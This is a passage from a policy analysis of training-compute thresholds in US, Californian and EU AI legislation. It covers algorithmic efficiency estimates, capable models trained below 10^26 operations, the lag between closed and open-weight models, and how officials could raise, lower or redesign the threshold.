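or less than 4 percent of the line. The same sum shows how much the line now lets through. A developer that stopped just short of 10^26 operations in December 2026 would get a model as good as one that took 2.7 × 10^27 operations with 2023 methods.

The 8-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, most of whom worked at Epoch AI. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Newer models are usually bigger as well as better designed, so the difficulty was to separate the two causes. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

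L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. They then let each parameter and each token count for more each year, and looked for the yearly rates that best explained the errors of all 231 models. Compute depends on the product of N and D, so the two rates combine. If parameters and tokens each became twice as effective every 16 months, compute would become twice as effective every 8 months.

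Their central estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3. The ends of that range serve as a fast and a slow case:

| Halving time | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (fast) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| 8 months | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4% |
| 14.3 months (slow) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16% |

All three rows assume that a trend measured up to 2023 continued for another three years. Ho and colleagues were wary of applying the formula over too long a period. It implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but they saw no gain that large in their data.

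### The dispute over the estimate

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small language model with a modern design, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and other researchers' results suggested that untested improvements added less than another tenfold, which puts the total for small models below 100-fold.

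Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest to improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger. The main one is the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. When they extended these curves to the sizes of real models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better 2022 rule for balancing model size against data. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters.

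A university or small company should not expect the compute savings the formula predicts, because the largest savings come only with large training runs. Both major improvements were already in use when the order set the line in October 2023. If most past progress came from these two discoveries, its average rate is an unreliable guide to later progress.

The paper also reports a 2025 critique by Whitfill, who argues that the estimate by Ho and colleagues may be about ten times too high in total, because large models and good methods tended to arrive together. Spread over nine years, a tenfold error would lengthen the halving time from about 7.5 months to just under 10. At that rate, what took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 6.6 × 10^24 in December 2026, still far below the line. The dispute therefore matters for predicting the requirement accurately, but much less for whether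 a fixed line loses its original meaning within a few years.

### Capable models below the line

Released models are a better test than the formula, at least where the developer has published the size of the model and of its training data. The 6ND approximation then gives the compute for the main training run:

| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
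|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

All three are Chinese open-weight models, and all used less than 7 percent of 10^26 operations. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model scored 87.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, against 84.4 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Meta model had come out five months earlier and took more than eleven times as much compute. Five months of progress at the 8-month rate would have cut the compute needed by about a third, so most of the difference must come from how well each company used the methods available. For example, DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, which Meta's model lacks. One exam is weak evidence,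 and V3 may also have learned from text written by other chatbots, in which case the count leaves out the compute used to produce that text.

American models can also be strong and fall below the line. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, 2026, has a score that the best publicly available closed model had first reached in June, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Raschka's label for it, "1.1T-A55B", follows the usual convention for a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that uses 55 billion of them for each token. With 55 billion, the main training run would reach 10^26 operations only after

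10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.0 × 10^14 tokens

Ergo would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach the line, roughly twenty times what DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Its main training run therefore very probably fell short, although reinforcement learning could have added a good deal of compute afterward.

These models match what the leading models could do some months earlier. For a while, the leading models were below the line too. OpenAI released GPT-5 as its new flagship in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training compute to continue that trend.

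The reason was a new kind of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training. With the new methods, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. OpenAI had not yet learned to apply these methods to its largest models and was under pressure from competitors, so it applied them to a smaller one.

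Epoch AI also found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. By the usual estimate for GPT-4, that is less than 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Three days after Epoch AI published this on September 26, 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938, a bill meant for the most advanced systems. Its only trigger is 10^26 operations, so by these estimates it would probably not have covered OpenAI's newest model.

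This seems to have been a temporary dip. Developers were increasing the new kind of training so quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that Epoch AI expected it to rival pre-training in cost within about a year, after which better models would again need larger runs. David Sacks's figure of about 10^27 operations for the leading models of November 2026 fits that prediction. But the same line may have missed several leading models in 2025, so whether it covers the leaders depends on which training technique improves models most at the time. GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, but the usual counting rules leave most experiments out.

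### Ability that a training count leaves out

Techniques that developers apply after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. These techniques can add far less than that to the operation count.

GLM-5.3, for example, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". The gains included an ability to attack software. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. That was slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into working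 attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on another test, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5.

Even so, an October 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim. Fixes to open-source software are often public before users receive the update, and anyone who studies them can work out what the flaw was. The model succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If GLM-5.3 is about the size of GLM-5, Z.ai would have had to use about 14 times as much compute on later training stages as on pre-training to reach 10^26 operations. A bill whose only trigger is 10^26 operations would very likely not cover the model.

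Training totals don't include *inference*, the computing a model does while it works. A model that reasons for longer can try several approaches and check its results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which researchers measured a model's hacking ability by how many hours a human expert would need for the tasks it could complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

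The same model produced both results without retraining. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, an attempt that generates ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, or one fifty-millionth of the compute line. Ten thousand such attempts would use only 0.02 percent of it.

Tools have a similar effect. A model that can run code and read the error messages will solve problems it would get wrong in a single written answer, and the software that connects it to those tools may require no training. Users can also run many copies of a model together. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and the training compute would be the same for one agent as for 700.

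In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the effects on regulation depend on where developers use the extra computing. If they use it mainly when customers run the model, its ability depends on each user's budget, and thresholds on training compute no longer identify the most capable systems. But the first models to equal human experts might then cost so much to run that they would change little at first, and published or stolen parameters would be worth less to someone who could not afford to run them well. If developers instead use the computing internally to produce better training data for the next model, Ord found the effects harder to predict. They could include a form of self-improvement that outsiders would have trouble following.

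His point about thresholds holds up well, but the protection from high running costs looks weaker, at least against hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports what a 100-million-token attempt to break into a simulated company network cost at advertised prices. It was about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. Few criminals would find that a serious obstacle, although neither model completed the attack as often or got as far as the best closed models.

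### Why large developers should meet new dangers first

Supporters of compute lines have a good answer to much of this. Efficient methods help the largest developers too, so a company with ten times the compute should still have the better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the argument in a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations, f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. Training methods turn those operations into performance:

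p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper hardware and better training methods have two effects, both of which can be large. The *access effect* is that any given level of performance costs less to reach over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that any given budget buys more performance over time.

As training methods improve, the company with the largest budget is the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack from start to finish. A mid-sized company follows later, and eventually a small research group does too, but by then the largest company has a stronger model. If this is right, a law that requires tests for only the largest models is enough to reveal each new danger when it first appears. The government can then prepare defenses before cheaper models catch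 up, perhaps with help from the stronger model. This pattern is also supported by the finding that larger training runs gain more from new methods, and by the fact that leading companies tend to keep their best methods secret.

The halving formula gives the length of the warning. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, another developer can reach it with fewer than 10^26 after

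h × log₂(C ÷ 10^26) months

| Compute when the danger first appears | Fast case (h = 4.5) | h = 8 | Slow case (h = 14.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4.5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10^27 | 15 months | 27 months | 48 months |

The formula includes only gains in pre-training. Followers also copy published ideas, apply the newest reinforcement learning and train on the leaders' outputs, so they can catch up much sooner than the formula predicts. This weakens the case for a fixed line, which would be strong with more than two years of warning, as in the middle of the bottom row.

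### How much warning is there in practice?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available measure, though it is imperfect for this purpose because an open model could also be above the compute line. It does show when an ability has spread beyond the control of the company that first developed it.

For each open model, Raschka counts the days between the release of its weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. But Kimi's weights had already been out for 29 of those days, so anyone preparing for an open model of that level had 64 days' warning. The best American open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

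Other general measures give somewhat longer lags. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so open models may be further behind than they appear on public tests.

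In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag the best closed models by about half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 matches the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model at hacking when it was released.

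| Measure | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at the release of its weights, general ability | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026, general ability | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

Planners can therefore reasonably assume that open models trail closed ones by two to four months in general ability and about six in hacking. These averages could be misleading for the abilities that matter most. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI's July figures compare open models only with closed ones from before those jumps. The lag also differs between skills. GLM-5.3 matched the leading models at finding known flaws but was well behind at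 exploiting them.

All of these measures count from when the closed model goes on sale, but the warning can start earlier, because a company has the model before its customers do. If officials had reviewed Claude Fable 5.1 for the full 90 days that S.5616 allowed, and Anthropic had held it back until they finished, the 64 days would have become 154. Testing before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, could add several more months. How useful a high compute line is therefore depends partly on how early the law requires the tests.

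### What the warning depends on

The argument holds only if a new danger first appears in a model above the line. In 2026 it probably would, if Sacks's figure for the leading models is about right. In 2025 it might not have, because GPT-5 and several of its rivals appear to have been trained with less than 10^26 operations. Specialized models are an exception in any year. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10^20 operations to train. Similar tools could help someone design a weapon even if no larger model had shown the same ability first.

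The leaders' advantage also shrinks when there is a limit to how well any model can do a task. Once a model finds nearly every flaw in a program, a better model cannot find many more, and cheaper ones catch up. The nearly equal CyberGym scores may be an early example of this, although they could also mean that the test has become too easy to separate the best models.

The gap between a leading developer and the next helps a government only if someone notices the danger before the second developer catches up. Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. The gap also disappears if the leading developer publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them.

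In six months, a software company can repair many flaws if it has access to a model that finds them, and AISI treats the lag as a period for this kind of work. Six months is much too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field that may favor the attacker, since even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. They conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should respond early where defense is unusually hard. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* is more specific about the time, predicting that any ability of the leading models will be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

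A warning from one model also gives officials no authority over later models trained with less compute than the bill's threshold. Suppose a test under S.2938 shows in March that a new model, trained with 10^27 operations, can help a novice make a pathogen. In September, another company finishes a model with the same ability, using 5 × 10^25 operations. The Energy Department would know what to look for, but the bill would not require the second company to submit its model for testing.

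## Who could move the line, and in which direction?

Someone would have to lower the compute line to require a test of that second company's model. The Commerce Department could have raised or lowered the line under the 2023 executive order. The later bills kept the order's number but gave officials much less freedom to change it.

### What officials could change on their own

S.2938, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, lets the Secretary of Energy "propose a new definition" of an advanced AI system, but the definition takes effect only when "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". Like any other law, the resolution needs to pass both chambers and get the President's signature, unless Congress overrides a veto. S.2938 sets no deadline for a vote and creates no fast track, so 41 senators could probably block the change with a filibuster. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress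 would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as lawmakers reserving the right to decide "when and how to recalibrate the line".

The Secretary could propose almost any change, including a lower line, a higher one or a definition based on dangerous abilities. But Congress can rewrite its own statutes without a proposal, so the clause mainly lets a department with test results give it finished wording. The Department must also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan must "account for ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". Congress would therefore hear every year that the line was becoming outdated, but it would not have to respond.

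S.5616, the 2024 U.S. Senate bill, gave officials even less power to move the line. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress "recommended changes, if any". The Secretary would have had to base them on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A newly discovered danger could therefore have justified a recommendation, but a growing burden on small companies could not.

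Of these three bills, only the July text of the FRONTIER Act, filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets an official move the line without a vote in Congress. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute figure and the revenue and spending amounts that define the two upper tiers, but may not decrease any of them. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review these limits, "determine whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision with reasons. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation and applies only to duties that arise later.

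The bill's instructions for setting the limits fit badly with this power to raise them but not lower them. Each limit should "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest, but if a limit is too high to do that, the Under Secretary cannot lower it. The Under Secretary must also consider advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the line, because it brings smaller developers' harmless models over it, while better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let dangerous models stay below it.

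The 180-day notice period is also odd. Notice normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but the Under Secretary can only change these limits in ways that remove duties. The delay mostly keeps harmless models covered for another six months.

An increase might also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the line to 10^27 and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations then proved dangerous. Going back to 10^26 would look like a decrease. The Under Secretary could argue that repealing the regulation only restores the number Congress chose, and agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but the bill doesn't settle whether this would be allowed. A careful official might therefore hesitate to raise the line at all.

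Under the July text, the Under Secretary can demand more from large developers but cannot extend coverage to developers outside its definitions. The bill requires a yearly review of the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary can tighten them.

Hashim and colleagues compare three newer proposals, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft, but do not discuss how officials could change who is covered. All three leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's November announcement, so a state that thought the federal line too high could presumably set a lower one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act left less room for that because it barred many state duties.

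### California and Europe

California's frontier AI law directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The Department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it. It can recommend widening or narrowing the law's coverage, but only the legislature can adopt the changes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

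The EU's AI Act gives the executive more power. The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold to keep pace with changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

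These procedures differ most in what happens when legislators do nothing. In Europe the Commission's change takes effect, whereas under S.2938 the Secretary's does not. Ordinary federal regulations work more like the European procedure. Congress can pass a resolution rejecting an agency's rule, but if it does not act, the rule stands.

### One dangerous model under each procedure

Suppose one of these bills has become law and, in March 2028, government evaluators find that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can help a novice make a pathogen. The developer gave the evaluators access voluntarily and now wants to end it.

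| Law or bill | What officials could do | Who else would have to act | Earliest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.2938 | Propose a new definition | Both chambers and the President | No deadline |
| S.5616 | Recommend a change | Both chambers and the President | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Nothing to the line | Congress, by amending the Act | No deadline |
| California | Recommend a change in the next yearly review | Legislature and governor | About 10 months by ordinary legislation, or 22 if legislators wait for the review |
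| European Union | Apply the existing rules | Nobody | Already covered |

The Energy Secretary could have a proposal ready within weeks, and Congress can act quickly when it is frightened. Without a visible emergency, though, the proposal would compete with other business for time in Congress. LegiScan shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and a bill to lower its line would probably go to both as well.

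The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not cover this model, because it applies only to frontier models and this one falls short of the definition. That would be true even if the same company also had a larger model above the line. The SAFE AI Act draft might cover it, because Jacobs describes the draft's emergency authority as a way to stop "dangerous models", although the legal text could still limit that authority to frontier models.

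In California, the Department could include the finding in its January 2029 report, and a law passed that year would normally take effect in January 2030. Legislators could also act on the news in 2028 without waiting for the report. Coverage would then begin in January 2029, or immediately if two-thirds of each chamber agreed. Even then, the California law would not require a government test.

The European result is due more to the lower threshold than to the power to change it. For a fairer comparison, suppose the model had used 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. The Commission could designate that one model without changing the threshold. It could also lower the threshold for all models, which would take at least the three-month objection period plus drafting time.

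The line could also cover too much. If a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless and its developer complained about the cost of compliance, the Under Secretary could propose a higher line under the FRONTIER Act, take comments for 60 days, spend another 60 on the final regulation and wait the required 180. The process would take about ten months, and the higher line would exclude every other model up to that size, including any dangerous ones. Still, the agency could make this correction itself, whereas only Congress can correct a line that covers too little.

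### Should officials be able to lower it?

The best argument for the one-way power is predictability. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations may commit tens of millions of dollars months ahead. Under the July bill, it knows that no regulation can put the model over the line before the run ends. If officials could lower the line, investors would have to guess what a future Under Secretary might do.

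The other argument is that an unlimited power to lower the line would let one official extend federal regulation to much of an industry. A line at 10^23 would have covered at least 324 models by May 2025, on Epoch AI's count. The July bill would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint that official without a Senate vote, while S.5616 required the Senate to confirm its Under Secretary, who had no power over the line. An administration could also use the power to burden a company it disliked, and established laboratories might lobby for a lower line to slow smaller rivals. Raising the line carries less of this risk and, by Schauer's reasoning about exceptions, looks like a smaller claim to power.

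The one-way power also answers David Sacks's objection that a compute line will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. It suits the dollar limits especially well, since inflation and growth push more companies over a fixed amount each year and those limits will mostly need raising. But even for the dollar limits, the power could not be used to move the research lab with no revenue into a higher tier.

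For compute, however, the trend in training methods favors a lower threshold, which officials cannot set. By the central estimate, the operations needed for a given ability have fallen to about 4 percent of the 2023 requirement. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. A company that the law covers unnecessarily loses money and time, and it has every reason to complain. If the law misses a dangerous model, nobody is certain to complain, because the people the model might harm do not know that it exists.

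The July bill requires a review every two years, but it covers only whether an increase is warranted. An Under Secretary who concluded that the line was too high would have no duty to publish that finding, which makes silence more likely. Congress could fix this without giving up any control by adding S.5616's requirement to recommend changes.

A limited power to lower the line would address some of the objections on both sides. Congress could set a minimum, such as 10^25 operations, and exempt training runs already under way. It could also make any reduction lapse after a year unless Congress approved it, so that officials could act without making the change permanent on their own. The case for keeping the decision in Congress is strong when crossing the line exposes a company to a sales ban, but much weaker when it leads only to a short screening test.

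### Lines that adjust themselves

Congress could avoid some of these fights by writing a formula into the law instead of a fixed number. A *relative line* would cover any model trained with more than a set share of the compute used for the largest model so far. If the largest took 10^27 operations, as Sacks's figure suggests, a one-tenth share would put the line at 10^26. This would keep the number of covered models fairly steady. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that about 15 new models a year would use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute.

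Officials would need to know the compute behind only the leading model, but its developer may regard that figure as a trade secret. Outside estimates are too rough, since a margin of three times in either direction could put the line anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. Mandatory reports would solve that problem but create a smaller one, because anyone could multiply the published line by ten to get the secret figure. Rounding the line would make that calculation less exact. Rivals just above the line could dispute the leader's figure and would have a strong motive to argue that it was too low.

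If officials fixed the line each January for all runs starting that year, a company could know in advance whether the law covered it. A line that moved whenever someone finished a larger model would be much harder to plan around.

The more serious problem is that a relative line would rise as the largest training runs grew. If the largest run grew 4.4-fold in a year, the line would move from 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26, and new models between those figures would not be covered, even if they were more capable than models the law previously covered. The pathogen model, at 2 × 10^25, would fall further below the line every year. A relative line makes sense for monitoring the newest models, but not for finding every model with a known dangerous ability.

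An *efficiency-adjusted line* does the opposite. It multiplies a model's actual operations by the improvement in training methods since a base date. For a model trained t months after that date, with a halving time of h months, the adjusted figure is

C × 2^(t/h)

With October 2023 as the base date, two models trained in December 2026 would have these adjusted totals:

| Halving time | Model trained with 10^25 | Model trained with 2 × 10^25 |
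|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 3.5 × 10^27 | 7.0 × 10^27 |
| 8 months | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| 14.3 months | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The larger model exceeds 10^26 in every row. The smaller model is covered if the halving time is 8 months but not if it is 14.3 months, and the best-known estimate is consistent with both. The smaller model's developer could hire an expert to defend the 14.3-month figure in court and might well win.

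If Congress or an agency set one industry-wide rate of efficiency gain, companies could calculate their coverage years ahead, but the rate would be wrong for many of them because small training runs seem to gain less from new methods than large ones do. Officials could instead measure each developer's efficiency by training a series of small models with its methods and comparing their errors with those of a reference series. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, used a related idea, calling for new tests after each fourfold increase in "effective compute". A single company can do this because it can compare its new models with its old ones on the same data. Comparing rival companies would require a common test text, access to their methods and a good deal of trust.

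An adjusted line also needs a floor, or the law would start to cover student projects. With an 8-month halving time, the actual compute needed to reach the line would fall to about 2 × 10^22 operations by December 2031. That much compute would cost about $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour, even if chips got no cheaper.

The remaining design leaves the line where it is and lets officials designate a single model after evaluating it. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, may use something similar for incident reports, since it has a provision headed "Designation of covered models". Designation is the most direct remedy for the pathogen model. Officials would have to measure the ability itself, under conditions they could defend, but would not have to make any claim about other models with the same compute.

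The developer could dispute the test, for example by arguing that novices could have found the same help in a textbook, so it would need a prompt appeal. It would also have the least advance warning under this design. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the kinds of ability that lead to designation and by giving developers a ruling before release if they ask for one, although a developer that suspected the ruling would be unfavorable might not ask.

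Officials would designate models one at a time. If ten companies could each build a model with the same ability using 2 × 10^25 operations, officials would have to find and evaluate all ten, including any that were never released. If the first model was open-weight, designation would come too late for the copies already downloaded, although it could require the developer to submit the next version for testing.
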